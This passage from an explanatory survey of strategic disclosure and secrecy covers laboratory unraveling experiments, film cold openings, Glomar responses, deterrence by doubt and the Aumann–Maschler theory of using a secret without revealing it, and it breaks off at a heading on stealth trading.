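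Jin and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the error, and most failed. People who had been senders in other rounds still guessed too high as receivers. In an extra round, receivers played for ten times the money against a computer that copied earlier senders, and they lost about the same fraction of what they could have earned. The researchers also showed the two groups whose members switched roles how often senders in their session had reported each number. That was enough to work out the average number held by senders who stayed silent, but the guesses did not fall in the next five rounds.

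Feedback after every round did work. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who had it guessed 1.50 on average after a silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers without it were still guessing about half a unit too high. Receivers who had just learned that their guess was too high lowered the next one. But those with feedback seem to have learned what to guess without learning why. When asked, they underestimated by 18 percentage points how often senders had reported a 2, the largest error of the three groups. That may be why the table of past behavior didn't help. Using it takes reasoning that receivers were bad at, while a receiver who keeps seeing that he guessed too high only has to guess lower. Even with feedback, the unraveling wasn't quite complete, as senders with a 2 still hid it a third of the time in the last five rounds.

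Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure should work best for qualities that buyers can check soon after buying, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. It should work less well for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which people rarely find out, and for houses, which they seldom buy. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, cite a field study that fits this. Before the law required fat labels, nearly all low-fat salad dressings stated their fat content, compared with 60 per cent of medium-fat dressings and 20 per cent of high-fat ones.

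In six experiments, Sah and Read found that consumers often failed to distinguish information that a seller had deliberately withheld from information that was missing for some other reason. Even when people noticed that an omission was deliberate, they judged it generously, assuming the worst only when it was very conspicuous and they could compare several sellers side by side. This helps sellers who try to profit from silence, because consumers will often treat it as an oversight.

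It also seems hard to help receivers by making the omission more visible. Farina and Leccese repeated the game with two secret numbers, so that a receiver might see one number and a blank where the other should be. Senders expected this to make receivers more suspicious, and their disclosure rate for a 1 or 2 rose from 16.5 to 33.4 per cent. But receivers were no more suspicious than before and still guessed close to 3 for a number they hadn't seen, so the senders gave up some of their advantage unnecessarily.

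Trusting receivers don't account for all the silence in these experiments. Farina and Leccese mention one in which a computer played the receiver, which ruled out naivety about the sender's motives, and some senders still withheld what they should have revealed. Those senders presumably made a mistake of their own or disliked disclosing. The trust also isn't limited to students and shoppers. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, found that the stock market misprices companies that give no earnings guidance, and they linked this mispricing to companies giving less guidance.

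### Films without reviews

Film studios normally show films to critics well before release, but sometimes they withhold a film until it opens to the public, which the industry calls a cold opening. If moviegoers reasoned like Grossman's buyers, they would assume that such a film was terrible, and the studio would gain nothing. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, compared 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 per cent more box-office revenue in the United States, after controlling for quality and other differences.

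Their follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), gives more detail on releases from 2000 to 2009. Critics gave the cold-opened films an average score of 30 out of 100 once they had seen them, and none scored above 67. Online users rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance, as one would expect if withholding the films from critics had attracted people who would have stayed home had they read a review. The extra revenue was smaller in Mexico, where films usually open after the American reviews are out.

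Brown and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people differ in how many steps of the unraveling they work through. A moviegoer who works through none assumes that a film without reviews is of average quality, and each step lowers that estimate. The model fits the data better than one in which every moviegoer reasons all the way to the end.

This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because studios chose which films to withhold. They may have chosen bad films that would have sold well anyway, perhaps because of an unusually good trailer. Brown and colleagues checked this by looking at advertising, since a studio with a great trailer for an awful film should spend heavily on showing it. But among cold-opened films, heavier advertising went with lower revenue. They still warn against treating the extra revenue as an effect of the cold opening. When they matched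 each cold-opened film from 2000 to 2005 with similar films that critics had seen, the advantage disappeared, and only the films from 2006 to 2009 showed it clearly.

Studios withheld about 6 per cent of films in the earlier period and 18 per cent in the later one. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated audiences, then learned from the takings faster than audiences learned from disappointing films. But they admit there may be other explanations for the increase.

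### Good news worth hiding

In all these cases the sender hides bad news. But a sender whose rivals are listening may want to hide good news, as Organ did when he bought tobacco without mentioning the peace. This violates the assumption that the sender gains whenever the receiver's opinion improves.

Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $200 million to whoever buys it. One bidder knows which, and his rival doesn't. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bid wins. If the informed bidder proves that the company is worth $200 million, the rival will bid close to that, and neither makes a profit. If he says nothing, the rival shouldn't bid more than $150 million, the company's average value. The informed bidder can then win a $200 million company with a bid just above $150 million.

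The rival has reason to bid even less. If he offers $120 million, the informed bidder will tend to outbid him when the company is worth $200 million and let him win when it is worth $100 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, the tendency of a less informed bidder to win when the prize is worth less than he hoped. Silence doesn't unravel here, because a bidder who knows that the company is worth $100 million makes no profit whether he speaks or not, so he has no reason to reveal the bad news. If such bidders did reveal it, the rival could infer from silence that the company is worth $200 million.

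*Strategic Nondisclosure in Takeovers* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2021) shows that the winner's curse can discourage a rival from taking part, and that an informed bidder therefore withholds favorable information even if he could always prove it. It also shows that stronger competition from the uninformed bidder can make the target's shareholders worse off and the informed bidder better off.

There is some evidence that buyers try to influence takeover prices through what they tell the public. Andrews (2021), in *Info Games*, reports a study that found many companies seem to slant the tone of their own announcements to push down the share price of a company they want to buy. This doesn't work in every merger, and it can provoke the target's shareholders. Because these companies slant their announcements rather than stay silent, the study supports the motive in the takeover model more than the prediction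 that bidders will say nothing.

Bertomeu and colleagues point out that a firm with a strong advantage may gain by announcing it rather than hiding it, because the announcement can discourage others from competing. A lamp maker would presumably publicize a design that nobody else can build and keep quiet about one that anybody could copy.

Disclosing good news can also lead people to expect further disclosures. Jin and colleagues mention a model in which a firm withholds a good result because disclosing it would make a later silence harder to explain. If a company announces its sales every spring that they rise, then the first spring it says nothing, investors will infer that sales didn't rise, but a company that has never announced its sales doesn't have that problem.

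## Ordinary secrecy and strategic opacity

When a company keeps its sales figures secret, investors still know that it has sales. With strategic opacity, people are unsure whether there is anything to hide, and the concealer can benefit from that doubt even when there is nothing. The two can look the same from outside, so the best way to tell them apart is to ask whether the concealer gains from keeping the information secret or from people's doubt that it exists.

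### What outsiders don't know

Ordinary secrecy hides the content of something that others know or expect to exist. Suppose a lamp maker has a recipe for a filament that lasts twice as long as anyone else's. His rivals know he has one because they can buy his lamps and time them, and he may even advertise it. He makes money because they don't know the recipe. Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* gives Google's search algorithm as an example.

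Suppose half the cars on a street have hidden alarms, and thieves can't tell which half. If the thieves leave the whole street alone, the owners without alarms are as safe as the owners with them. Those without alarms have no recipe or device to keep secret, but they benefit from strategic opacity because the thieves are unsure.

Ordinary secrecy and strategic opacity differ in what happens if outsiders learn for certain whether there is something to find, but nothing else about it. The lamp maker loses nothing, since everyone already knew he had a recipe. The owner of a car without an alarm loses all her protection. Someone with nothing to find can therefore gain from strategic opacity but not from ordinary secrecy.

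Outsiders may also know that a country has a capability but be unsure of its extent. In 2008, they knew that India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons but were unsure whether either country had intercontinental missiles that could carry them.

### Secrets that nobody suspects

In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets, whose existence outsiders don't suspect, from shallow secrets, whose existence they at least suspect. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) applied the distinction to governments. If an agency withholds photographs of detainee abuse, they are a shallow secret when the public knows the agency is withholding them, and a deep secret when the public has no idea the agency has them.

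The target of a shallow secret can choose to look for it or demand that the keeper reveal it. Scheppele presumed deep secrets to be unjust because their targets never get that choice. But Pozen points out that a surprise party is also a deep secret.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. In his example of a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, the secret becomes shallower if the president announces that the man will be removed "by any means necessary". It also becomes shallower if a few Justice Department lawyers hear of the plot, even though the public knows no more than before, because the lawyers are more likely than CIA officers to object.

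Depth measures what other people know, so it can't show whether the concealer wants them to be in doubt. If the public half suspects that the photographs exist, the agency may have planned it that way, or it may have tried to keep a deep secret and partly failed. A useful test is whether the concealer would prefer everyone to be sure that there was nothing. The agency would probably like everyone to be sure that there were no photographs, but the owner of the car without an alarm certainly wouldn't want everyone to be sure that there was no alarm.

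### Neither confirm nor deny

OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates disputes over requests for government records, describes an American operation that began as a deep secret and ended in an official refusal to say whether any secret existed. In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA wanted to raise it without the Soviet Union finding out, so the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that his company Global Marine was building a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, began the salvage in June 1974. The Soviet government did not learn the ship's real purpose at the time.

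But burglars stole private files from Hughes's office, including papers about his agreement with the CIA, and in February 1975 the press broke the story. A journalist then asked the CIA for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release their records unless an exemption applies. An agency that withholds a record normally admits that it has it. The CIA instead replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having the information, and added that any such information would be classified. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response. According to OGIS, a Glomar response protects the fact that a record exists, while an ordinary refusal protects what is in it.

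The practice of neither confirming nor denying is older than the Glomar Explorer. Langbart (2024), in *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, found a June 1878 order in which the Secretary of State told his staff to answer neither yes nor no when outsiders asked about the department's past, current or planned actions.

A Glomar response works only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. Judge Millett (2025) explained why in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*. A privacy group had asked six agencies for records on whether surveillance had picked up the communications of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. The National Security Agency (NSA) argued that if it truthfully said it had no records on persons A and B but refused to answer about person C, everyone would conclude that C had come up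 in its surveillance. This is the same unraveling as in the five lamps example, and the agency prevents it by refusing to answer about anyone. The court also held that an agency need not search its files before refusing, so the official who signs the letter may not know whether any records exist.

Surveillance agencies gain from uncertainty about whom they monitor. If the NSA admitted that it wasn't monitoring A and B, its opponents would know that they could safely talk to A and B. Otherwise, they presumably have to be careful with everyone, including people whom nobody is monitoring.

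Many other Glomar responses have a different purpose. *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, counted more than 5,000 from nearly 300 agencies and their branches in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The NSA sent just over half of them. Of the rest, 79 per cent cited the exemption for law enforcement records and 66 per cent the one for personal privacy, and many cited both. The FBI and the CIA supplied no figures, so the actual proportions may differ.

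In a typical privacy case, a requester asks for the investigation file of someone the public has no reason to think was ever investigated. The agency refuses to say whether a file exists, because confirming one would damage his reputation. It uses the same wording as the NSA, but the doubt this creates is only a side effect of protecting him, and he would be better off if people were sure there was no file. The CIA's reply about the submarine is somewhere in between. The agency would have preferred everyone to go on believing the ship was for mining, and it turned to creating doubt when they stopped.

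### Deterrence by doubt

Economists have studied strategic opacity most closely in models of war. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) traces the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to an Iraqi general's description of Saddam Hussein's weapons policy.

Suppose an attacker gains 4 by striking an unarmed state and loses 6 by striking an armed one. If *p* is the chance that the state is armed, a strike is worth on average

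4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

which is positive only if *p* is below 0.4. If half of such states are armed, a strike loses 1 on average, so the attacker leaves them all alone. If inspectors then visit every state and publish what they find, the armed states are as safe as before, but the attacker strikes all the unarmed ones.

The armed states in this example have no reason to prove their strength, because nobody is attacking them. That changes if some attackers are bolder. Suppose one attacker in five would gain 8 from striking an unarmed state, and would still lose 6 from striking an armed one. When half the states are armed, the bold attacker expects to gain 1 and strikes. An armed state can now protect itself by proving that it has weapons. Once every armed state does so, attackers can infer that a state offering no proof is unarmed, and even the cautious attackers strike it. Before the disclosures,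 each state faced a one-in-five risk of attack. Afterward, the armed half face no risk and the unarmed half are sure to be attacked, so the average risk rises to one in two.

*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) describes this problem for two countries in an arms race. Each country wants to reveal its arsenal when it is large, to discourage attack. Silence then suggests a small arsenal and invites attack, so in the end both reveal everything. With no uncertainty left, one of them attacks in almost all circumstances. Before knowing how strong they will be, both countries would expect to do better if neither could prove its strength.

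### Why armed states keep quiet

If armed states always revealed their weapons, doubt about who was armed could not protect anyone. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) offers a reason for armed states to keep quiet. Inspectors can verify that a state has weapons, but not what its leader intends to do with them.

Suppose one armed state in ten has a leader who might pass his weapons to terrorists, and leaving him alone would cost the attacker 15. As long as nobody knows who is armed, leaving a state alone costs the attacker 0.5 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.75 on average. That is less than the 1 it expects to lose by striking, so it still holds back. If one state then proves that it is armed, the attacker must either strike and lose 6 or risk losing 15. It strikes if it thinks the chance that this state's leader is dangerous is above 6 in 15, or 40 per cent.

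In Baliga and Sjöström's model, dangerous leaders value having the weapons in peacetime more than others do, so they would gain more from any announcement that prevented an attack. The attacker therefore has some reason to think that a leader who announces having weapons is dangerous. An announcement could easily raise the attacker's estimate of that probability from 10 per cent to more than 40. An armed state that expects this reaction stays silent.

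The reason isn't conclusive, because the same model has another equilibrium in which every armed state lets the inspectors in. Attackers then learn nothing about a leader from his openness, and they strike an armed state only if they would have struck regardless. The silent equilibrium also requires the dangerous leader to be very dangerous. In the example, an attacker loses 10 more by striking an armed state than by striking an unarmed one. If it lost less than 10 by leaving a dangerous leader alone, proof of weapons could only discourage attackers, and armed states would always provide it.

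Some evidence suggests that governments think this way. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who told American scientists that if they went home and said the North already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it. They also cite the view that Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons deters its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. A government that wants weapons mainly for prestige has to show them, so leaving others in doubt suits only governments that care more about safety.

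### Doubt in place of weapons

So far we have assumed that half the states are armed regardless of what anyone does. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state chooses whether to build weapons, and doubt about whether it has them can reduce the number of states that build them.

Ignoring dangerous leaders, suppose that weapons cost 1 to build and that an attack causes a loss of 10 for an unarmed state but only 5 for an armed one. If inspectors publish what they find, attackers strike unarmed states and spare armed ones, so every state builds weapons.

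Benson and Wen point out that even without inspections, some states must build weapons. If doubt alone deterred attackers, no state would build them, and there would be no doubt left. But if more than four states in ten built them, no attacker would strike and the weapons would be wasted. In equilibrium exactly four in ten build weapons. A strike then gains nothing on average, so attackers are willing to strike sometimes and hold back at other times. They strike one time in five, because at that rate weapons that save a state 5 in an attack are just worth their cost of 1. Six states in ten do without weapons that inspections would have made them build.

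Baliga and Sjöström note that if each state privately knows what its own weapons program would cost, states with low costs build weapons and the others don't. An attacker who can't see those costs faces the same odds as if governments chose their weapons policies at random.

Fewer states are armed under this doubt, which benefits an attacker that is at all worried by armed states. The small states do worse, each losing 2 on average, either from attacks alone or from attacks and the cost of weapons. Under inspections, each would have lost only the 1 it spent on weapons.

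If half of all weapons programs fail, the small states prefer to avoid inspections and leave the attacker in doubt. With inspections, every state would try to build weapons and the half that failed would be attacked, for an average loss of 6, compared with 4 without inspections. The attacker now prefers inspections, because it can use them to learn which states to strike.

Knowing whether a state is armed helps a potential attacker only if it could change the decision to attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doves never attack and hawks attack whether or not the state is armed, so both prefer doubt because it leads to fewer weapons. Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power send a message first. In one equilibrium, some of the types between doves and hawks demand inspections, while hawks send the same conciliatory message as doves. This works only if hawks are rare enough. Otherwise the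 message doesn't reassure the small state, which builds weapons anyway.

Benson and Wen doubt that opacity is often this helpful. In their model, the big power can also pay the small one to give up its weapons. They find that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections usually make peace more likely. The big power is also more willing to pay when it can verify disarmament. They note that 190 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and only four remained outside it. These numbers are weak evidence about deterrence by doubt, because most of those countries probably never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up little by signing.

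### When doubt brings on an attack

Uncertainty leads attackers to make mistakes. In the example above, four in ten strikes hit an armed state that the attacker would not have attacked if it had known the state was armed.

Doubt can also put an unarmed state in danger. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models an attacker that wants to destroy a bomb but has no wish to strike a state without one. The state can prove it is unarmed by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than suffer the loss of face at home or abroad. The attacker's spies are sometimes wrong, so it may strike an unarmed state that keeps its facilities closed.

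In the equilibrium of this game, the attacker may strike a state that has no bomb but refuses inspection, even when spies correctly report that there is no bomb, because the attacker can't be sure the spies are right. Attackers with poor intelligence are the most aggressive, and worsening the attacker's intelligence never makes the state less likely to build a bomb. A government that hopes to be safer by leaving its enemy in doubt therefore needs to know whether the enemy would attack because it suspects weakness or because it suspects weapons.

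### Hiding things by publishing them

Concealers can also create doubt by revealing too much. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, argue that outsiders can see a piece of information only if it meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning that somebody recorded and stored it. Somebody must approve its release, perhaps because the law requires it. It must also be accessible, meaning that people know it exists and can find and understand it without too much effort.

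An organization can block any of the three. A school board that has to meet in public can settle matters beforehand at an unofficial, unrecorded meeting. American state governments had to disclose what public universities paid their staff, but the figures used to be kept in binders at the statehouse, where few people went to read them.

Stohl and colleagues add that information can meet all three conditions and still be hard to find because there is so much else to read. They call this inadvertent opacity when nobody intends it, as when people get so many messages that they ignore an important one. They call it strategic opacity when someone who has to disclose a fact deliberately buries it among unimportant ones. An organization may also brief chosen audiences before it publishes the full information, so that those audiences think they already know the contents and don't read it closely.

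Whether burying a fact also counts as opacity in the sense used here depends on how much it would cost to find. Suppose a customer sues a company, and the company hands over a million pages, which may include a memo that would win her $1 million. Having the pages read would cost her $200,000, so she pays only if she thinks the chance that the memo is there is above one in five. If she thinks the chance is lower, her doubt protects the company, and it would lose that protection if it had to say whether the memo was there. If the reading cost $2 million, she wouldn't pay for it even if she were sure the memo was there, so the company would be keeping an ordinary secret.

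### Telling the two apart

The best way to tell strategic opacity from ordinary secrecy is to look at how the concealer behaves when it has nothing to hide. A lamp maker without a secret recipe has no reason to avoid questions about recipes, whereas the NSA has to refuse to answer questions even about people it has never monitored. Outsiders can rarely tell at the time whether there is anything to hide, but a past refusal can be evidence of strategic opacity if it later turns out that there wasn't.

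Ordinary secrecy and strategic opacity also differ in what the concealer treats as a breach. The lamp maker would sue a worker who sold the recipe but wouldn't mind a newspaper reporting that the recipe existed. An opaque concealer resists confirming even what newspapers have already printed, as the CIA did in 1975.

Refusing an easy chance to clear oneself is a weaker sign. A state whose bomb factory is empty may still turn inspectors away because they would also see its radar, or because its leader would lose face. Some organizations refuse out of habit. Costas and Grey describe organizations with such ingrained cultures of secrecy that they keep more secrets than they need to.

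The same silence can be ordinary secrecy towards one audience and opacity towards another. Costas and Grey argue that people keep things secret because they are valuable, but also often value things because they are secret. If the lamp maker keeps his recipe in a vault and advertises the fact, the vault hides the recipe from his rivals and makes his customers wonder how special it is. If the recipe is unremarkable, he benefits only from his customers' uncertainty.

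An agency sometimes keeps refusing to confirm what many people already believe. A lawyer for a Guantánamo detainee asked the CIA for records about its "operational control" of Camp VII, part of the prison, and the CIA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that such records exist. *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability*, a statement by the ACLU, which represented the lawyer, criticizes the court for allowing this despite public evidence that the records exist. According to the summary in the Justice Department's *Connell v. CIA* (2024), the judges held that official statements can undermine a Glomar response but that unofficial evidence does not. They found that the official statements the lawyer cited did not contradict the CIA's reasons for refusing.

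## Using a secret without revealing it

Someone who refuses to answer any questions can still give a secret away by acting on it. If the police seize a shipment an hour after every phone call between two smugglers, the smugglers will stop using the phone. The police can protect their wiretap by letting some shipments through, but then the wiretap is less useful to them.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as part of a consulting project, begun in 1965, on the Geneva disarmament talks. Aumann described the work in *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005). He and Maschler noticed that the two sides negotiated repeatedly and that neither knew how many weapons the other had. Anything the Americans proposed in one round might tell the Russians something about the American arsenal, which could change what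 the Russians did in later rounds. With Richard Stearns, Aumann and Maschler developed the theory in reports written between 1966 and 1968, which MIT Press published in 1995. Aumann summed up the main lesson as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

### Two games with opposite answers

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) introduces the theory with three small games. In each, a fair coin toss selects state A or state B, and only the informed player sees the result. The two players then play the same game repeatedly, moving at the same time. Both see every move, but the opponent doesn't see the payoffs. Whatever the informed player gains, the opponent loses, and both care about their average payoff over a very long run.

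In an invented example of one of these games, a thief knows which of two warehouses, north or south, holds all the valuables. The security firm that pays for any losses doesn't know, and it has only one guard. Each night the thief enters one warehouse and the firm guards one. The thief gains 1 if he enters the full warehouse while the guard is at the empty one, and nothing otherwise. The firm sees which warehouse he entered, but it doesn't count the losses until the end.

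If the thief goes straight to the full warehouse on the first night, he has an even chance of avoiding the guard, so he expects to gain 1/2. But his choice reveals where the valuables are, so the firm guards that warehouse from then on and he gains nothing more. If he instead ignores what he knows and tosses a coin every night, he enters the full warehouse half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times. He then expects to gain 1/4 every night, for a total of 3/4 by the third night. If he knows which night will be the last, he can use his knowledge then, because the firm will have no later night to respond.

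Reversing the signs of the payoffs reverses the advice. Suppose a convoy crosses a river every night by one of two bridges, and enemy gunners shell one of them. Only the convoy's commander knows which bridge is weak and which can withstand any shelling. He loses 1 if the convoy is on the weak bridge when the gunners shell it, and nothing otherwise. If he always uses the strong bridge, the gunners learn his secret on the first night, but knowing it doesn't help them. If he chose bridges at random to keep the secret, he would lose 1/4 a night on average.

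### Revealing part of a secret

In Renault's remaining game, the opponent can guess the state or refuse to guess. The opponent pays 4 for a wrong guess and nothing for a correct one. The informed player chooses the top row or the bottom row, which matters only if the opponent refuses to guess. In that case, the opponent pays 2 if the row matches the state (top for A, bottom for B) and receives 2 if it doesn't.

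If the informed player ignores his secret, the row matches the state half the time, so the opponent declines to guess and pays nothing on average. If the informed player always matches the row to the state, the opponent learns the state, guesses correctly and again pays nothing.

He can do better by holding a single lottery at the start. He picks the matching row with probability 3/4 and the other row with probability 1/4, then plays the row he picked in every round. An opponent who sees the top row becomes 75 per cent sure that the state is A. On average, the opponent then loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 by guessing A, 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 by refusing to guess, and 3 by guessing B. The opponent therefore loses at least 1 a round on average, even knowing how the lottery works.

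The odds of 3 to 1 come from balancing the opponent's options. If the row matches with probability *m*, the opponent loses 4(1 − m) on average by guessing the state that the row suggests and 4m − 2 by refusing to guess. The opponent picks the option with the smaller loss, so the informed player does best when the two losses are equal, at m = 3/4.

The table shows the payoffs to the informed player. The rows list his moves, separated by a slash, and the columns list the opponent's moves.

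| Game | Payoffs in state A | Payoffs in state B | Earnings per round if he ignores the secret | If he reveals it fully | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bridges | −1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing | 4, 0, 2 / 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 / 0, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler found a single rule that gives the best possible result in every game of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent assigns to state A, and let *u(p)* be what the informed player earns per round by ignoring his secret when the opponent's belief is *p*. For the warehouses, *u(p)* = p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. For the bridges, *u(p)* = −p(1 − p), which is lowest there. For the guessing game, *u(p)* peaks at 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4 and drops to zero between them.

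A lottery like the one in the guessing game moves the opponent's belief away from *p*. The new belief may be higher or lower, but on average it must equal *p*, because Bayes' rule doesn't let anyone expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Within that limit the informed player can produce any beliefs he likes. To do so, he sends each signal with probability

P(signal | state) = P(signal) × (belief in the state after the signal) ÷ (prior belief in the state)

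In the guessing game, this gives 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4 for the matching row. After the lottery he ignores his secret, so he earns *u* at whichever belief resulted. His average payoff is the height at *p* of a straight line joining two points on the graph of *u*.

His best choice is therefore the highest such line, which lies along a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Mathematicians call the string's height the concavification of *u*, written cav u, and by the theorem, cav u(p) is exactly what the informed player can earn per round in the long run. Over the warehouse hill, the string lies on the graph, so he should reveal nothing. Over the bridge valley, it runs straight from one end to the other, so he should reveal everything. In the guessing game, it runs flat between the two peaks at height 1, but if the opponent is already 90 per cent sure of the state, it touches the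 graph again and the informed player should reveal nothing more.

The informed player can't do better by releasing information slowly. Starting from a belief *p*, the squared changes in the opponent's belief add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, however long the game lasts. From p = 1/2 that total is 0.25. A change of ten percentage points uses up 0.01 of it, so on average there can be at most 25 rounds with changes that large. In a long game, the belief therefore barely moves in almost all rounds. In those rounds the informed player is barely using his secret and earns little more than *u*. The average of *u* over all the beliefs the opponent may end up with cannot exceed the height of the string at *p*.

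### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes long-run averages, and a secret can earn something extra in a game of limited length. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, explains that the total over *N* rounds is N × cav u(p) plus an extra amount that grows no faster than the square root of *N*. In one model of a market, two traders repeatedly name prices for an asset, and the higher bidder buys a unit from the other. The game would be fair if neither trader knew the asset's value, so a trader who does know it earns only the extra amount. Playing a hundred times as many rounds multiplies that trader's profit by only about ten. If prices must be whole numbers of cents, the total profit stays below a fixed limit however long trading lasts, because even the smallest price change reveals a good deal.

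*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, December 2025) extends the theorem to players who care about something other than their average payoff. An investor might also dislike fluctuations, for example, or a research program might succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. The extension covers any payoff that would stay the same if the players had acted differently in a finite number of rounds. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p), and he still needs to release information only once, at the start. He gains nothing by releasing it in stages, because the opponent can wait until he has finished, and the rounds spent waiting don't affect the payoff.

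With average payoffs, the opponent has a strategy that holds the informed player down to cav u(p) whatever he does. But in an example by Castellon Koltun and colleagues, the informed player can guarantee only 1/4, while the opponent has no single strategy that is sure to keep him below 1/2. The opponent can hold him to 1/4 only by knowing his strategy in advance, so the result depends on which player can predict the other's strategy.

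The original theorem also doesn't cover the situation in Geneva, where both sides had secrets. In *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, Gensbittel and Renault (2018) report that Aumann and Maschler showed such a game may have no value when it lasts forever, meaning there is no amount that one side can guarantee itself and the other can hold it to. Mertens and Zamir later proved that the values of finite games approach a limit as the games get longer. Gensbittel and Renault extend this result to secrets that change at random over time. In the simplest case, a player who has given something away can stop using his secret for a while, and the opponent's belief drifts back to where it would have been without the leak.

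### When a second opponent is watching

A government may want to hide the size of its arsenal from one country but show it to another. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) studies an informed player who plays a separate game against each of two opponents at the same time, when both opponents see the moves in both games. In one example, he plays the warehouse game against one opponent and the guessing game against the other, and the same coin toss decides the state in both.

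If the opponents couldn't see each other's games, he would earn 1/4 in the warehouse game and 1 in the guessing game, or 1.25 per round. But the lottery he uses to earn 1 in the guessing game also moves the security firm's belief to 1/4 or 3/4. At either belief, he earns only 3/16 in the warehouse game, so his total falls to about 1.19.

Pahl proves that the informed player can avoid this loss in some equilibria. All three players follow a fixed schedule of moves that doesn't depend on the state, and the informed player earns the full 1.25. The opponents have no reason to depart from the schedule, because he could then switch to strategies that earn him just as much without their cooperation. In other games no such equilibrium exists, and using the secret against one opponent reduces what he earns against the other.

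### Hiding among other people's orders

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the opponent sees every move. If the opponent gets only random signals of the moves, the informed player can use the secret more freely without revealing it. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, notes that an observer can never tell apart two ways of playing that produce the same signals with the same frequencies. A stock trader has a similar advantage, since other people's orders arrive along with his.

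*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider who knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Other traders, whom economists call noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of all the orders. Because they compete with each other, they set the price equal to the value they expect given that total.

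Let *v* be the share's true value and *p₀* its expected value before trading, and let σᵥ be the standard deviation of *v*. Let *u* now stand for the noise traders' total order, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, and let *x* be the insider's order. Both *v* and *u* follow bell curves. In equilibrium,

x = (σᵤ ÷ σᵥ) × (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ)

Here λ is the price impact, the amount by which each extra share ordered raises the price. The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀)x − λx², which is greatest when he orders x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ shares. The market makers know that he trades this way and choose the λ that makes the price right on average.

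Suppose the share is worth $50 on average with a standard deviation of $2, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Each extra share ordered then raises the price by a hundredth of a cent. An insider who knows the share is worth $53 buys 15,000 shares. He expects to pay $51.50 a share and make $22,500. If he bought 30,000, he would push the price to $53 and make nothing. Averaged over all possible values of the share, his expected profit is σᵥσᵤ ÷ 2, or $10,000. The market makers break even, so the noise traders bear the loss.

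The insider's order varies as much as the noise traders' orders do, so half the variation in the total comes from him. One round of trading therefore removes half of the market makers' uncertainty, measured by the variance. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $2 to about $1.41.

If noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much, earns twice as much and still reveals exactly half of the private information. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that, other things being equal, an insider can make more money in a widely held and frequently traded stock.

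With many rounds of trading, the insider spreads his orders out. In the limit where trading is continuous, Kyle finds that the price impact stays constant and that by the end the price reflects everything the insider knows. The noise gives the insider time to profit from his secret, but his trading eventually reveals it, which agrees with Aumann's lesson.

The result assumes a single insider who learns one piece of information. *Kyle Meets Friedman* points out that company insiders and hedge funds usually get their information over time. It models an investor who gets information this way and must disclose his trades after making them.

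### Stealth trading

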